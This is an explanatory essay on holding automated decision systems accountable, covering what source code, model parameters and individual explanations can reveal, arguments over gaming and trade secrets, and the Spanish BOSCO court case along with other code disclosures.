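# Oversight of automated decisions: what source code and individual explanations can and cannot show

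## What is an automated decision system, and what does it mean to hold one accountable?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that a human relies on to make one. Welfare agencies use these systems to decide who qualifies for a benefit, lenders use them to grant or refuse credit, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will commit another crime. Supporters expect more consistent decisions at lower cost. Critics fear that the software will repeat old biases on a larger scale, and that nobody outside the agency or firm will be able to tell.

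People who want these systems under control usually ask the agency or firm either to publish the source code (the program's instructions as its programmers wrote them) or to give each person the reasons for their own result. Lawmakers often also require a human to review the software's output.

### Rules, models and data

Some automated decision systems consist only of rules that a programmer wrote. A benefits eligibility checker might grant a claim if the household's monthly income is below a limit and a child under 18 lives at the address. These conditions come from a statute or a policy manual, and anyone who can read the program can find them in its code.

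A learned model is a decision rule that a program derives from past data, and no programmer writes it. Suppose a lender has records of several thousand old loans, with some facts about each borrower and a note of whether they repaid. A training program searches for the numbers, known as parameters or weights, that make a formula fit those outcomes as closely as possible. With only two facts per borrower, and with invented numbers, the result might be:

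score = 2 − 1.5 × (missed payments in the past two years) + 0.1 × (years at current address)

The lender approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with one missed payment and three years at the same address scores 0.8 and gets the loan. If the training program had used a different set of old loans, it might have set the weight on missed payments at 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the same applicant would score −0.2 and be refused. The source code, which only multiplies, adds and compares with zero, would be identical in both cases. It would also be identical if a clerk entered two missed payments instead of one by mistake, which would lower the score under the original formula to −0.7 and also lead to a refusal.

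People who demand to see "the algorithm" could mean any of four things: the source code, the model's parameters, the data used to train it, or the input data about one applicant. These go wrong in different ways, and someone who has only one of them can't reconstruct the others.

Strandburg (2019) points out in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that developers often rely on "found data", which somebody collected for another purpose, and so have to predict whatever outcome the records happen to contain. A judge deciding on bail would like to know how likely the defendant is to commit a serious crime, but the records may show only arrests for any crime, which are a loose and biased stand-in. Even a model that predicted arrests perfectly and ran on flawless code would not estimate the risk the judge needs to know.

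Real models also use far more than two facts. Strandburg notes that a large number of inputs can make even a simple formula hard to follow, and deep learning models can't be written out as an ordinary equation or decision tree. A model whose rules are too complex for a person to grasp is usually called inscrutable.

The term "automated decision system" should cover systems that are easy to understand as well as inscrutable ones. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which tells federal departments when they must follow the country's rules on automated decisions, includes hand-written rules alongside regression, neural networks and generative AI. It excludes programs that apply a plain legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because these replace nobody's judgement. That seems reasonable for an age limit, but few benefit rules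 are as clear. Before a program can compare even "income" with a threshold, somebody has to choose how to define it.

### Deciding and recommending

A fully automated system makes the decision by itself. More often, a system gives an official an output such as a risk score, a ranking, or a recommendation to approve or deny. Strandburg wrote in 2019 that full automation of consequential decisions was uncommon and would probably stay so, for both legal and moral reasons.

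Governments differ on whether the second arrangement counts as automated decision-making at all. The Canadian guide covers it in full. A system is in scope if it produces a score or summary that an officer reads before deciding, or if it settles one intermediate point in a longer process, even though the officer makes the final decision. By contrast, California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (California Privacy Protection Agency), applies its rules to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Under the regulation, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the replacement is not substantial only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The final rules kept this exemption for human involvement, according to the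 law firm Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

California's rules on automated decisions do not cover an agency or firm whose staff meet all three of those conditions, but a Canadian federal department with the same arrangement would have to comply with the directive. California's approach places a great deal of trust in the reviewer. Canada's broader definition is more useful for studying how these systems work because it allows for the possibility that a score shapes a decision even when a competent officer signs it.

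### Who needs to know what

The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The operator is the agency or firm that uses the system and answers for its decisions. An overseer is a court, regulator, auditor or other body with the right to examine those decisions and impose consequences.

A decision subject needs to know that software played a part, which facts about her it used, what decided the result and where she can object. She is often the only person who can immediately tell whether the facts are right. But she can't see a pattern from her own case. If a lender turns down ten thousand people for the same bad reason, each of them sees one refusal. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, makes this a central objection to an individual right to explanation, because the right does not address effects that appear only in the aggregate, most obviously discrimination against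 a group.

Overseers need information about the system as a whole: how often it errs and for whom, what outcome the developers trained it to predict, and what evidence persuaded the operator that it was good enough to use. Strandburg cites the scholars Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, who go further and argue that institutions should justify their design choices to regulators and other public oversight bodies with real powers, rather than to individuals.

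The operator often doesn't know all of this itself, because it bought the system. Bloch-Wehba, in the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, cites a study of American federal agencies in which nearly half of 157 uses of AI came from commercial vendors or partnerships with private firms. The vendor may keep control of the source code and training data. Knowledge is also divided within an agency. Strandburg distinguishes the people who set a system's goals, the people who turn those goals into criteria, and the adjudicators who apply the criteria to cases. Each group depends on explanations from the others, so a caseworker given an unexplained score has a practical problem well before any court gets involved.

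### Accountability as a relation

Strictly speaking, nobody can hold a program accountable, because no court can fine it and no minister can dismiss it. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a paper on a Dutch court case, includes a definition by the scholar Maranke Wieringa, who treats algorithmic accountability as an ordinary accountability relationship in which the parties are people and institutions and the topic is an algorithmic system.

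Most writers on the subject take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who was writing about the European Union, not software. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. Under his definition, an actor is obliged to explain and justify his conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For automated decisions, the actor is the operator and the forum is the overseer.

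The last condition is the contested one. Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens disagrees because, in his view, the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He then loosens the requirement from "sanctions" to "consequences", because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish anyone but still obtain redress, sometimes through a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. Since only the possibility of consequences is required, an operator can be accountable for years without paying a fine.

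Scholars also disagree about who belongs in the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside the developer or operator and the regulator, with courts often acting as arbiter when people claim harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that people harmed by blameworthy action are almost always entitled to a place in the forum and to demand an explanation. That moral claim is hard to dispute, but a person who can demand an explanation and cannot act on it lacks part of what Bovens describes. In practice, she usually gains that part through a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. It therefore helps to distinguish the "decision subject" from the "overseer", even though a decision subject may prompt an overseer to act.

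People often confuse accountability with several related ideas. A case in which an agency's software rejects a claim for housing benefit shows how they differ.

- If the agency has put its eligibility program on a public website, that is transparency. Bovens calls openness of this kind a very important prerequisite for accountability but not sufficient, since it doesn't require any particular forum to scrutinise anything.
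- If the agency writes to the claimant that her recorded income was above the limit, that is an explanation. It tells her how the result came about.
- A justification would have to show that the result was right: that the law permits the agency to calculate income as it does, and that the method is a fair one.
- If she can send in her payslips and have someone reconsider the claim, she can contest the decision.

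The agency could publish the code, explain every refusal and correct individual mistakes on request, and still be unaccountable if no outside body had the power to ask why so many mistakes occurred or to make the agency stop. It could also be accountable to an auditor with full access while showing the claimant nothing.

### What there is to examine

Bovens's definition asks the actor to account for conduct, and most of an operator's conduct happens outside the model. Johnson, an applied ethicist at the University of Virginia, objects for a similar reason that the public debate looks too narrowly at algorithms and their opacity, when accountability is a social practice made up of actors, forums and shared norms. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, turn this into a working list of four stages at which an overseer can examine a decision process:

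1. Commissioning: why the operator wanted a system, and what it asked for.
2. Model building: which data the developers used, and how they trained and tested the model.
3. Decision-making: what went into the system in actual cases, what came out, and what staff did with it.
4. Investigation: how the operator or an outside body checks the process afterwards.

Source code belongs to the second stage and an individual explanation to the third, so an overseer with both would still not know why the agency bought the system.

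Reviewers can examine a stage only if someone kept records at the time. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish records *about* a system (risk assessments, test results, staff manuals), which roughly document what should happen, from records *from* it (logs of what it did and how people used it), which document what does happen. They also surveyed 100 practitioners and found that some employees resist the record-keeping that accountability rules impose. Keeping records changes the work they describe and can become surveillance of the staff.

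Kroll argues that operators can be held accountable even for an inscrutable model. Whoever puts a system into use has judged it fit for some purpose and must have had reasons, which an overseer can demand whether or not anyone can follow the model's arithmetic. In his view, an operator who deploys a learned model without having thought about what it should capture has committed malpractice, and "inscrutable" is a poor excuse. This is convincing as a claim about responsibility, but it helps less with understanding individual decisions. A lender may have excellent evidence that its model predicts repayment and no idea why the model rejected one particular applicant. Strandburg is more cautious. She thinks rule-makers can and should check the training data, the inputs, the predicted outcome and the test results, but that none of this is equivalent to scrutinising the logic of the rule.

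### Two remedies, and a person in the loop

People who argue for publishing source code assume that reading it can reveal faults. Code is a written record, which makes it a natural target for public records laws that let any citizen request government documents. Bloch-Wehba reports that litigants used the US Freedom of Information Act to obtain a computer model behind federal greenhouse gas policy. She also reports that many scholars think such disclosure is naïve for systems too complex to understand. The assumption is clearly more plausible for the eligibility checker than for the credit score, because most of the credit score's rule is in its parameters.

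Individual explanations rest on a different assumption, that a stated reason lets a person judge the decision. Proposals for a legal "right to explanation" are based on this idea. Bloch-Wehba observes that it suits vendors, since a firm can in theory explain an outcome without giving up a trade secret. She worries that it recasts a question about public control of government as one about individual rights. Separately, the stated reason may be untrue, and a person who hears it may be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one.

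People review automated decisions because any fixed rule will eventually be applied to a case its makers did not foresee. Strandburg describes two ways that conventional rule-making deals with this. The makers read the rule over in advance and try to imagine how it could go wrong, and they leave the officials who apply it some room for common sense and moral judgement. Nobody can read over an inscrutable model in this way, so more depends on the official, who must be ready to override the model's recommendation.

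She can do that well only if she can tell what the machine left out. Strandburg compares two rules. A court can apply the legal blood-alcohol limit for drivers without knowing why the legislature picked that figure, but a judge can't sensibly depart from the sentence that official guidelines suggest without knowing the basis for the suggestion. A bail judge who is given only a risk score has the same difficulty. She may have heard that the defendant started a job last week, but she doesn't know whether the score already reflects it.

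## What can be learned from a program's source code, and what cannot?

A bail judge who doesn't know how a risk score is calculated could ask to see the program's source code, and legal scholars have long recommended similar disclosure to the public. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair. They point out that even experts struggle to predict a program's behaviour from its code, and that a decision depends on much besides the code. They also argue that an operator can prove some things about a program without revealing it, and that publication can do harm, for instance by showing tax cheats how to avoid an audit.

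How far this holds depends on the program and on what the reader wants to find out.

### Reading code and running it

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Suppose the central line of a benefits checker is:

if income < 1500 and children > 0, grant the claim; otherwise, refuse it

An analyst can see at once that the program uses two facts, that a household with an income of exactly 1,500 gets nothing, and that all incomes below the limit have the same effect. She can also see which facts the program doesn't use. If nothing in it refers to nationality, for example, it can't treat two otherwise identical claimants differently because of their nationality.

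Few real programs are that short, and people who read longer ones miss mistakes. Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users, came from a common programming mistake that allowed improper access to a program's memory. The code was public and had passed an open-source vetting process, but the mistake went unnoticed for two years. Kroll and colleagues report that even the best commercial tools for finding this kind of mistake missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the errors they were designed to detect.

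One famous failure in security software shows that permission to read code doesn't ensure that anyone reads it well. It doesn't show how often readers succeed, and security software is harder to check than a benefits rule. Deliberate concealment makes checking harder still. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest try to write code that looks innocent to other programmers but does something malicious, such as miscounting votes.

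Dynamic testing means running the program and examining its output, either on real cases or on cases the tester makes up. Either way, the tester sees only a small sample of what the program could do. For example, a form with thirty yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible sets of answers. Strictly speaking, the tester can't conclude anything from a test about an untested case, even one that differs very slightly.

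A tester who can't see the code also has trouble interpreting the results. If two similar applicants get opposite decisions, the programmer may have written an exception for one of them, the applicants may fall on opposite sides of a reasonable boundary, or the rule may be erratic. The outputs look the same in all three cases.

Reading a program's code and running it work best together. A tester who has read the line above needs only four cases to check it: incomes of 1,499 and 1,500, each with and without a child. Without the code, she would have to guess where the boundary was. Access to the code also offers some protection against a program that behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat an emissions test, and an outsider with the code would have had a chance of finding the lines responsible.

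This is a reason to disclose source code, provided that the recipients can also run it. Kroll and colleagues accept that white-box testing, in which the tester can see the code, is more powerful than testing from inputs and outputs alone. But they argue that neither reading the code nor testing it gives certainty about a program that was not designed to be examined later.

### What no general method can decide

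Part of that complaint rests on a mathematical result. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as "never grants a benefit to a household above the income limit". No method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

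Suppose a perfect checker could examine any program and determine whether it ever pays a household above the limit. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, pays every household. The new program pays households above the limit only if P finishes, so checking it would tell us whether P finishes. Turing showed that no method can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

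The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but we can still know everything about some particular programs, such as the two-condition benefits checker. Kroll and colleagues infer that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. This claim is too strong for small programs, but it is a sensible warning about large ones.

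Designers can also avoid the problem by writing programs in a restricted way that makes proof possible. Some programming languages make the Heartbleed mistake impossible. Aviation engineers use related techniques to ensure that guidance software never crashes, and researchers have verified entire operating systems.

To do this, the designers first write a specification, a list of facts that must stay true whatever data the program receives. They then produce a computer-checkable proof that the code satisfies the specification. In 2017 this was still expensive and done mostly by specialists. Kroll concluded in 2018 that when a system is impossible to examine, its designers have made a choice, since they could have built it to support examination.

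A proof of this kind shows only that the program meets its specification. If an agency's specification contains the wrong income limit, a program proved to meet it will apply the wrong limit every time.

An operator can give an overseer a proof instead of disclosing the code. Cryptographic methods even allow an agency to prove that it fixed its rule before it saw the applicants, without revealing the rule. Such methods mainly establish procedural regularity, which means that the operator applied one rule, fixed in advance, in the same way to everyone. That rule could still be unlawful, and Kroll and colleagues say that regularity doesn't make a policy good. To determine whether the rule is lawful, somebody still has to examine its content, in code or in some other precise form.

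### One training program, two rules

With learned models, the trouble with source code is more basic than bugs or undecidable properties, because the rule comes from the data.

Consider a very simple training program. It looks at old loans and tries out rules of two kinds: "approve anyone with at most so many missed payments" and "approve anyone with at least so many years at the same address". For each possible cut-off, it counts how many old borrowers the rule would have got wrong, either by approving someone who defaulted or by refusing someone who repaid. It keeps the rule with the fewest mistakes. Two lenders run this same program on their own (invented) records:

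| Lender | Missed payments | Years at address | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | repaid |
| A | 1 | 6 | repaid |
| A | 2 | 2 | defaulted |
| A | 4 | 7 | defaulted |
| B | 0 | 5 | repaid |
| B | 2 | 8 | repaid |
| B | 0 | 1 | defaulted |
| B | 1 | 4 | defaulted |

For Lender A, the program chooses the rule "approve anyone with at most one missed payment". For Lender B, it chooses "approve anyone with at least five years at the same address". Each rule makes no mistakes on that lender's four loans. A would approve an applicant with no missed payments who moved house two years ago, and B would refuse them. Someone with three missed payments and ten years at one address would get the opposite results. A journalist who obtained the training code from both lenders would find the two files identical and could not tell from them which fact either lender's decisions depend on.

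Kroll and colleagues conclude that a reviewer can learn very little about a learned model from source code alone. That is right about the rule, but in this example she would still learn which two facts the program could use, that "good borrower" meant one who repaid, and that the program treated turning away a reliable customer and lending to an unreliable one as equally bad. Somebody chose to treat those errors as equal, and that choice deserves questions. She would also need the finished rule to find out how the lender treats applicants. To judge whether five years at an address ought to matter, she would need to know whose loans were in the records.

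### Whether this was the code, and all of it

Even a complete set of rules may behave differently on different computers. Most programs rely on other people's software, known as dependencies, and the same line of code can do something very different when the version of one dependency changes. Programs may also react to the time of day, their settings, or other programs running on the same machine. An agency that publishes only its own files may therefore leave out the cause of a strange result.

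Random choices are even harder to check from source code. Tax authorities and airport security staff sometimes select people at random so that nobody can prepare, and the US visa lottery uses chance to allocate a limited number of visas. Suppose a program gives a taxpayer a one-in-a-hundred chance of being audited. If it selects her, the code can't show that anything improper happened, because that result was always possible. But an official could have run the draw thousands of times in a few minutes and kept the result he wanted. Recording the number that started the random sequence makes the draw repeatable, but it doesn't show how many other starting numbers he tried first.

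Other systems change too fast for published source code to stay current. Engineers continually adjust search rankings and spam filters in response to people who try to game them. Some learned models update themselves after every decision, so any published version is out of date as soon as it appears. For anyone to examine a decision later, the operator would have to keep the exact version of the system that made it.

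Finally, people may suspect that the operator published one program and used another, or that an official ignored the program and acted on a whim. Logs of what the program did might show whether either happened, but they are ordinary files that someone with access can rewrite.

For a plain rule-based program, this last worry is less serious than it sounds. A claimant with the published code and her own data can have somebody run it and compare the result with the agency's decision. If they differ, she has strong grounds for an appeal. If they match, she has received the decision that the published rule gives, though she hasn't proved which program the agency used. She still can't tell whether the agency made an exception for somebody else. Checking that would take an overseer with access to many cases.

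### Gaming, privacy and trade secrets

Operators who resist disclosure usually say that people would "game" the system. If the tax authority published the signs that trigger an audit, evaders would remove those signs from their returns and keep evading. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that this can happen but think operators claim it far too readily. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acting for another person has interests of their own. In their account, operators act for the public, and secrecy can protect the public's interest or merely hide poor work.

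They hold that publication seriously increases the risk of gaming only if several conditions are all met. The facts in the model must be a loose proxy for what the operator really wants to know. People must be able to change those facts, and the better result must be worth the effort. The change must also improve the result without making the person more deserving of it. If a borrower learns that missed payments count against her and starts paying on time, she has become a better borrower and the lender loses nothing. But if she learns that a stable address counts in her favor and gives her parents' address, she has gamed the system. People cannot game factors they cannot change, such as their age or the developers' choice of training data.

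Cofone and Strandburg argue that an accurate stand-in for a trait is usually hard to fake. A charity that wants committed staff could look for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, and few uncommitted people would do that just to get a job. Many would volunteer for ten hours once, but that is a poor test of commitment anyway. Cofone and Strandburg allow a narrow exception for accurate signs that people can drop at will. If the police identify gang members by who visits a particular hideout, the gang can meet somewhere else.

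This exception may be wider for learned models than they suggest, since training programs pick up any correlation that helps prediction. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers because good clothes go with higher incomes. The model might have a low error rate until applicants found out and began to dress up. He answers that the lender should have rejected such a model anyway, because clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. That is a fair answer for credit, but it helps less in detecting tax evasion, where evaders choose which traces to leave and investigators may have no better evidence.

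Privacy is a good reason not to publish tax returns, medical records or the results of individual decisions, but a much weaker reason to withhold code, which needn't contain anyone's data. Outsiders who have only the code can't rerun real cases, which is an argument for giving somebody confidential access to both the code and the data.

Trade secrecy exists largely so that firms can recover what they spend on new ideas before competitors copy them. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this justification does not apply when a government builds its own system, because the public has already paid for it. It is weak when an agency commissions a system, since the vendor can include development costs in its price. They take it more seriously for ready-made products that a firm develops at its own expense. Even then, secrecy may last longer than the investment justifies, because competitors cannot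 take apart a lender's model as they could a machine they bought. The model stays inside the lender, and each applicant sees only one result.

### Publishing error rates and restricting the code

Cofone and Strandburg recommend giving different information to different audiences, although much of this debate treats disclosure as all or nothing. For example, the public could see how often the system wrongly approves and wrongly refuses people, overall and for each major social group, while only regulators see the code. An applicant can't learn from these error rates how to raise her score, and a competitor can't build a model from them.

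If the figures showed that a system wrongly refused one group far more often than another, the operator would have to justify the difference, and an unconvincing answer would lead to further disclosure. The figures can also be used to check the operator's excuses. For example, a lender whose model already approves many people who go on to default can't have been very worried about approving undeserving applicants, so its sudden concern about gaming should raise suspicion.

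More detailed material could go to an independent auditor, an expert agency, or a court that orders the parties to keep it confidential. The EU's highest court has taken a similar approach to trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg concede that these intermediaries have interests of their own and that it matters who pays the auditor.

The proposal is difficult to carry out because measuring error rates requires knowing the right answers. A lender finds out whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have done so. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an operator with no error estimate for an important system has failed a minimum standard, and that anyone can count approvals by group without knowing who deserved one. This is a good reply to an operator that never checked. But a careful lender would still have to estimate its wrongful refusals from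 assumptions, and should publish those assumptions next to the figure.

### When the code contains the legal rule

Error rates are also of little use to someone who thinks an agency has misread the law. That person needs to see the rule the agency applied, and when programmers have written the rule by hand, the code is the most exact statement of it. The Spanish dispute over BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for an electricity discount, was about hand-written rules of this kind.

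Kroll and colleagues observe that laws are often deliberately vague, whereas code has to be precise. Suppose a statute gives a benefit to households where "a child lives at the address", and a child spends half of each week with each parent. The statute doesn't specify whether either household qualifies, so the programmer has to choose a rule. If the rule is "at least four nights a week", neither parent gets the benefit, because the child spends an average of three and a half nights with each. Officials may never have discussed this rule, and it may not appear in any published policy. In practice the programmer has made law, and a court can't review that choice if nobody outside the agency knows about it.

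The usual objections are weak here. A claimant who arranges her affairs to meet a legal condition has normally qualified for the benefit, and the condition should have been public anyway. The rules contain no personal data. If the government wrote the program, it has no investment to protect from competitors. Static analysis is also most reliable on explicit conditions like these, although people reading the code of a benefits system with thousands of them will still miss mistakes.

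An agency that publishes such code should also publish its tests. Kroll notes that software developers often regard tests as the best and most current documentation of a system. For a benefits program, each test would pair an example household with the result the agency expects. A welfare lawyer who can't read code could check whether the examples include a child with two homes and, if they don't, ask why.

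## What has happened when the code of a decision system was disclosed?

The Spanish government released test material for BOSCO and a description of how the program was supposed to work, but it refused to release the code. The dispute over that refusal lasted seven years.

BOSCO checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. A ministry provides the program, but electricity companies operate it. An employee enters the details of the applicant and her household, and the screen shows a green or red flag. The companies have to follow the flag, as Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) noted in the judgment that ended the dispute, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). A red flag comes without reasons, unless the program couldn't complete the check. An applicant who disagrees can complain to the consumer protection services, but she has to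 do so without knowing why she got a red flag.

### How Civio found wrong refusals without the code

Spain tightened the rules for the discount after a court ruling in 2016, and existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. Some people who were turned down contacted Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates public bodies. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), describes one of them, a retired widow whose income was above the normal limit. By that account, the regulations entitled her to the discount anyway because she was a pensioner and a widow, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio later told the Supreme Court that it had found errors affecting widows, and that the program required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations did not mention.

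People can spot mistakes like these without the code. The conditions for the discount are in public regulations, so anyone who knows them and the applicant's circumstances can work out the right answer and compare it with the flag. A borrower turned down because of a credit score can't do this, because no public text specifies what her score should have been.

The comparison doesn't reveal the cause, though. Suppose a program contained these two lines, which are invented:

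1. If income is above the limit, refuse the claim and stop.
2. If the applicant is a widowed pensioner, grant the claim.

The program would never reach the second line for a widow with a higher income. Swapping the lines would correct the result for her and everyone like her. But the same refusal could come from an employee's typing mistake, or from a gap in one of the government databases that BOSCO consults. In that case the code would be fine and only one record would need correcting. An investigator with the code and the widow's data could tell which it was. The difference matters because a mistake in the code affects every similar applicant, which the Supreme Court called its multiplier effect.

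The number of recipients can't show how common the mistakes were. FSFE reports that about 1.5 million people got the discount after the new check, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the conditions. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) gives different figures, 1.1 million out of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries. Many eligible households presumably never applied, and Civio blamed a complicated application process and poor information about refusals as well as the software.

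### What the government released and what it withheld

Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's code in 2018 and got no answer. It complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, Spain's freedom of information authority, which partly upheld the complaint in February 2019. The ministry had to release the technical specification, the results of tests comparing the program with that specification, and any other document that would explain how BOSCO worked, but it could keep the code secret as intellectual property.

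The case files collected in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* include the functional analysis and the use cases that the ministry supplied. A functional analysis sets out what a program is supposed to do, and use cases describe particular ways of using it. A lawyer can compare these documents with the regulations and would be able to see if the specification left out widowed pensioners, for example. But if the specification is right and a programmer implemented it incorrectly, only the code, or a test that happens to cover the kind of applicant affected, would expose the mistake.

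### Two courts refuse access

Civio sued for the code and lost twice. The first court ruled against Civio on 30 December 2021, and the Audiencia Nacional, the national court that heard the appeal, upheld that ruling on 30 April 2024.

The appeal judges thought copyright was enough to decide the case. Public bodies can own intellectual property, including software that their staff write, and the judges saw no reason to treat BOSCO differently.

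They also relied on a report from the industry ministry's head of information technology, whose unit ran BOSCO. He warned that an attacker could study the code to find a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about and so haven't patched. The attacker might then read applicants' incomes or learn which of them were disabled or victims of gender violence. The attacker might also get into other government databases, impersonate the ministry to deceive people, or use its computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio called the government's technical arguments bizarre. The worry about cryptocurrency is strange, but the underlying concern is reasonable, since attackers do read source code when they can get it. However, the same warning applies to nearly any program.

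In their third argument, the government's lawyers said that BOSCO was only a tool and that the resulting decision was what mattered legally. They said a court could examine whether a refusal was lawful without looking at the software. The appeal court accepted this argument.

That is true of a single refusal that reaches a court. But an applicant who was given no reasons for the refusal must first suspect a mistake, then pursue a complaint over a discount on her electricity bill. If she wins, the company corrects her bill, but the program may keep refusing other people for the same reason.

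By the time Civio took the BOSCO case to the Supreme Court, the transparency council had begun to favour access to public algorithms in other cases. It withdrew from the defence, so only the government's lawyers still opposed disclosure.

### The Supreme Court orders access

The Tribunal Supremo heard the parties on 8 July 2025 and gave judgment on 11 September. It overturned both earlier rulings and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

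Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright covered BOSCO, but the court held that this did not by itself justify withholding the code. Under Spain's transparency law, restrictions on access must be justified and proportionate, so a public body that relies on copyright has to show why the likely harm outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The mere risk that somebody might use the code without permission was not enough.

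Like Cofone and Strandburg, the court saw much less need to protect an investment when the state writes a program to perform a public duty and isn't competing in a market. The court added that if the ministry feared misuse, it could forbid Civio to share the code, make Civio sign an undertaking about its use of the code, or impose a duty of confidentiality.

The court weighed this modest risk against the importance of the decisions. BOSCO determines whether people in a weak social and economic position get help with their bills. The Spanish data protection agency had concluded in November 2024 that the program makes automated decisions under European data protection law and is more than a tool that staff consult. Spanish public bodies must also give reasons for their decisions. The court held that when a program decides, those reasons are found in the parameters that the programmers have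 written into the code.

The judges gave particular weight to the fact that no independent authority checked such programs. Without the code, people affected by BOSCO had few means of control other than going to court. A government could therefore argue in a later case that public disclosure is less necessary when an expert regulator has full access, a question the court did not decide.

On security, the court could not reopen the factual finding that disclosure makes a program's vulnerabilities more serious, but it could examine what the lower courts had concluded from it. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government security body, had stated that the risk rises for any application whose code becomes known. If that were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain a public program's source code, and the legislature had not created such an absolute exception. The lower courts had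 never weighed the risk in this case against the reasons for access.

The Supreme Court found that the government had not described the security risk specifically enough. The code contains no applicants' personal data, and Civio had not asked for any. The government had also tried to play down BOSCO's importance by calling it merely auxiliary. The court counted this against the government, because a security flaw in such a narrow program would have limited effects.

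The court added that disclosure might improve security, because officials would take more care and outside experts could report flaws. It seems right that the judges presented this only as a possibility, since the Heartbleed bug stayed in public code for two years. The government had failed to justify secrecy, so the decision doesn't depend on outsiders finding every flaw. Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, even though the subject was sensitive.

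They also rejected the documents released in 2019 as a substitute for the code. A functional explanation describes how the program is meant to work, but Civio wanted to check whether the actual instructions followed the law. For a rule-based program like BOSCO, this distinction is sound and is the strongest reason to disclose code as well as specifications.

### How far the judgment reaches

The court said that transparency about automated decisions may "on occasion" require access to source code, and that judges have to weigh the interests in each case. This is narrower than Civio's description of the ruling, which was that it applies to any program that a public body uses in ways that affect citizens. The case for disclosure was unusually strong for BOSCO, because the common objections about gaming and trade secrets hardly apply to a government's own program for applying public rules. A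 tax agency that used a vendor's fraud model could raise both objections more convincingly.

The order also gives access to the code to Civio, not to the public. Civio could publish it only if the ministry didn't impose the kind of confidentiality condition the court suggested. Under such a condition, Civio's experts could search for errors, but other programmers couldn't check their work. That may be acceptable if the alternative is no access at all, but it would be hard to reconcile with the court's hope that several independent reviewers would make the program safer.

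FSFE points out that the BOSCO precedent is binding only in Spain. A Dutch court refused to order parliament to release the code of Debat Direct, an app that shows live debates, although far less depends on it than on BOSCO. France has treated source code as a kind of government document since 2016, but its courts have sometimes blocked access.

Almost a year after the Spanish judgment, there was still little evidence that the code had revealed anything. *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, as it stood in August 2026, presents the ruling as a chance to find out whether BOSCO has further errors, but reports none. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) announces a €25,000 grant to Civio from the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports litigation over digital rights. Civio will use the money to find out which public bodies are failing to comply with the judgment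 and what excuses they give, and to choose two or three cases for further litigation. Its targets include algorithms in the social security and public employment services. Neither account establishes that the ministry has delivered BOSCO's code, and the only faults they mention are those Civio revealed in 2019, long before it won the right to see the program.

Even with the current code, Civio might not be able to explain the 2018 refusals, because the programmers may have changed the faulty lines since.

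### Code that did reveal something

Four other widely reported disclosures went further than BOSCO. The five cases differ mainly in how much of the decision rule was in the files that outsiders received.

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse samples containing DNA from several people. It calculated how strongly a sample pointed to a suspect, and prosecutors used the results in criminal cases. The examiner's laboratory kept the code secret until 2016, when a federal judge ordered it to show the code to the defence. Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert, read the code and found that under certain conditions the program left some of the DNA data out of its calculation, which the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory maintained that this made little difference. In 2017 the judge lifted the confidentiality order at the request of ProPublica, an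 American investigative newsroom, which then published the code. By then the laboratory had switched to another program for new cases.

A defendant who saw only the final figure would have had almost no chance of noticing the missing data. The code proved that the step existed, but not whether it had changed the outcome of any trial. To find that out, somebody would have to run the program with and without the step on the DNA data from the case, and then consider the rest of the evidence.

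The French family benefits fund uses a statistical score to choose which recipients to investigate for mistakes and overpayments. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained the code of older versions and published its analysis in 2023. The files included the weights in the formula, so the group could calculate scores for imaginary households. It found that a low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum-income benefit all raised a household's score.

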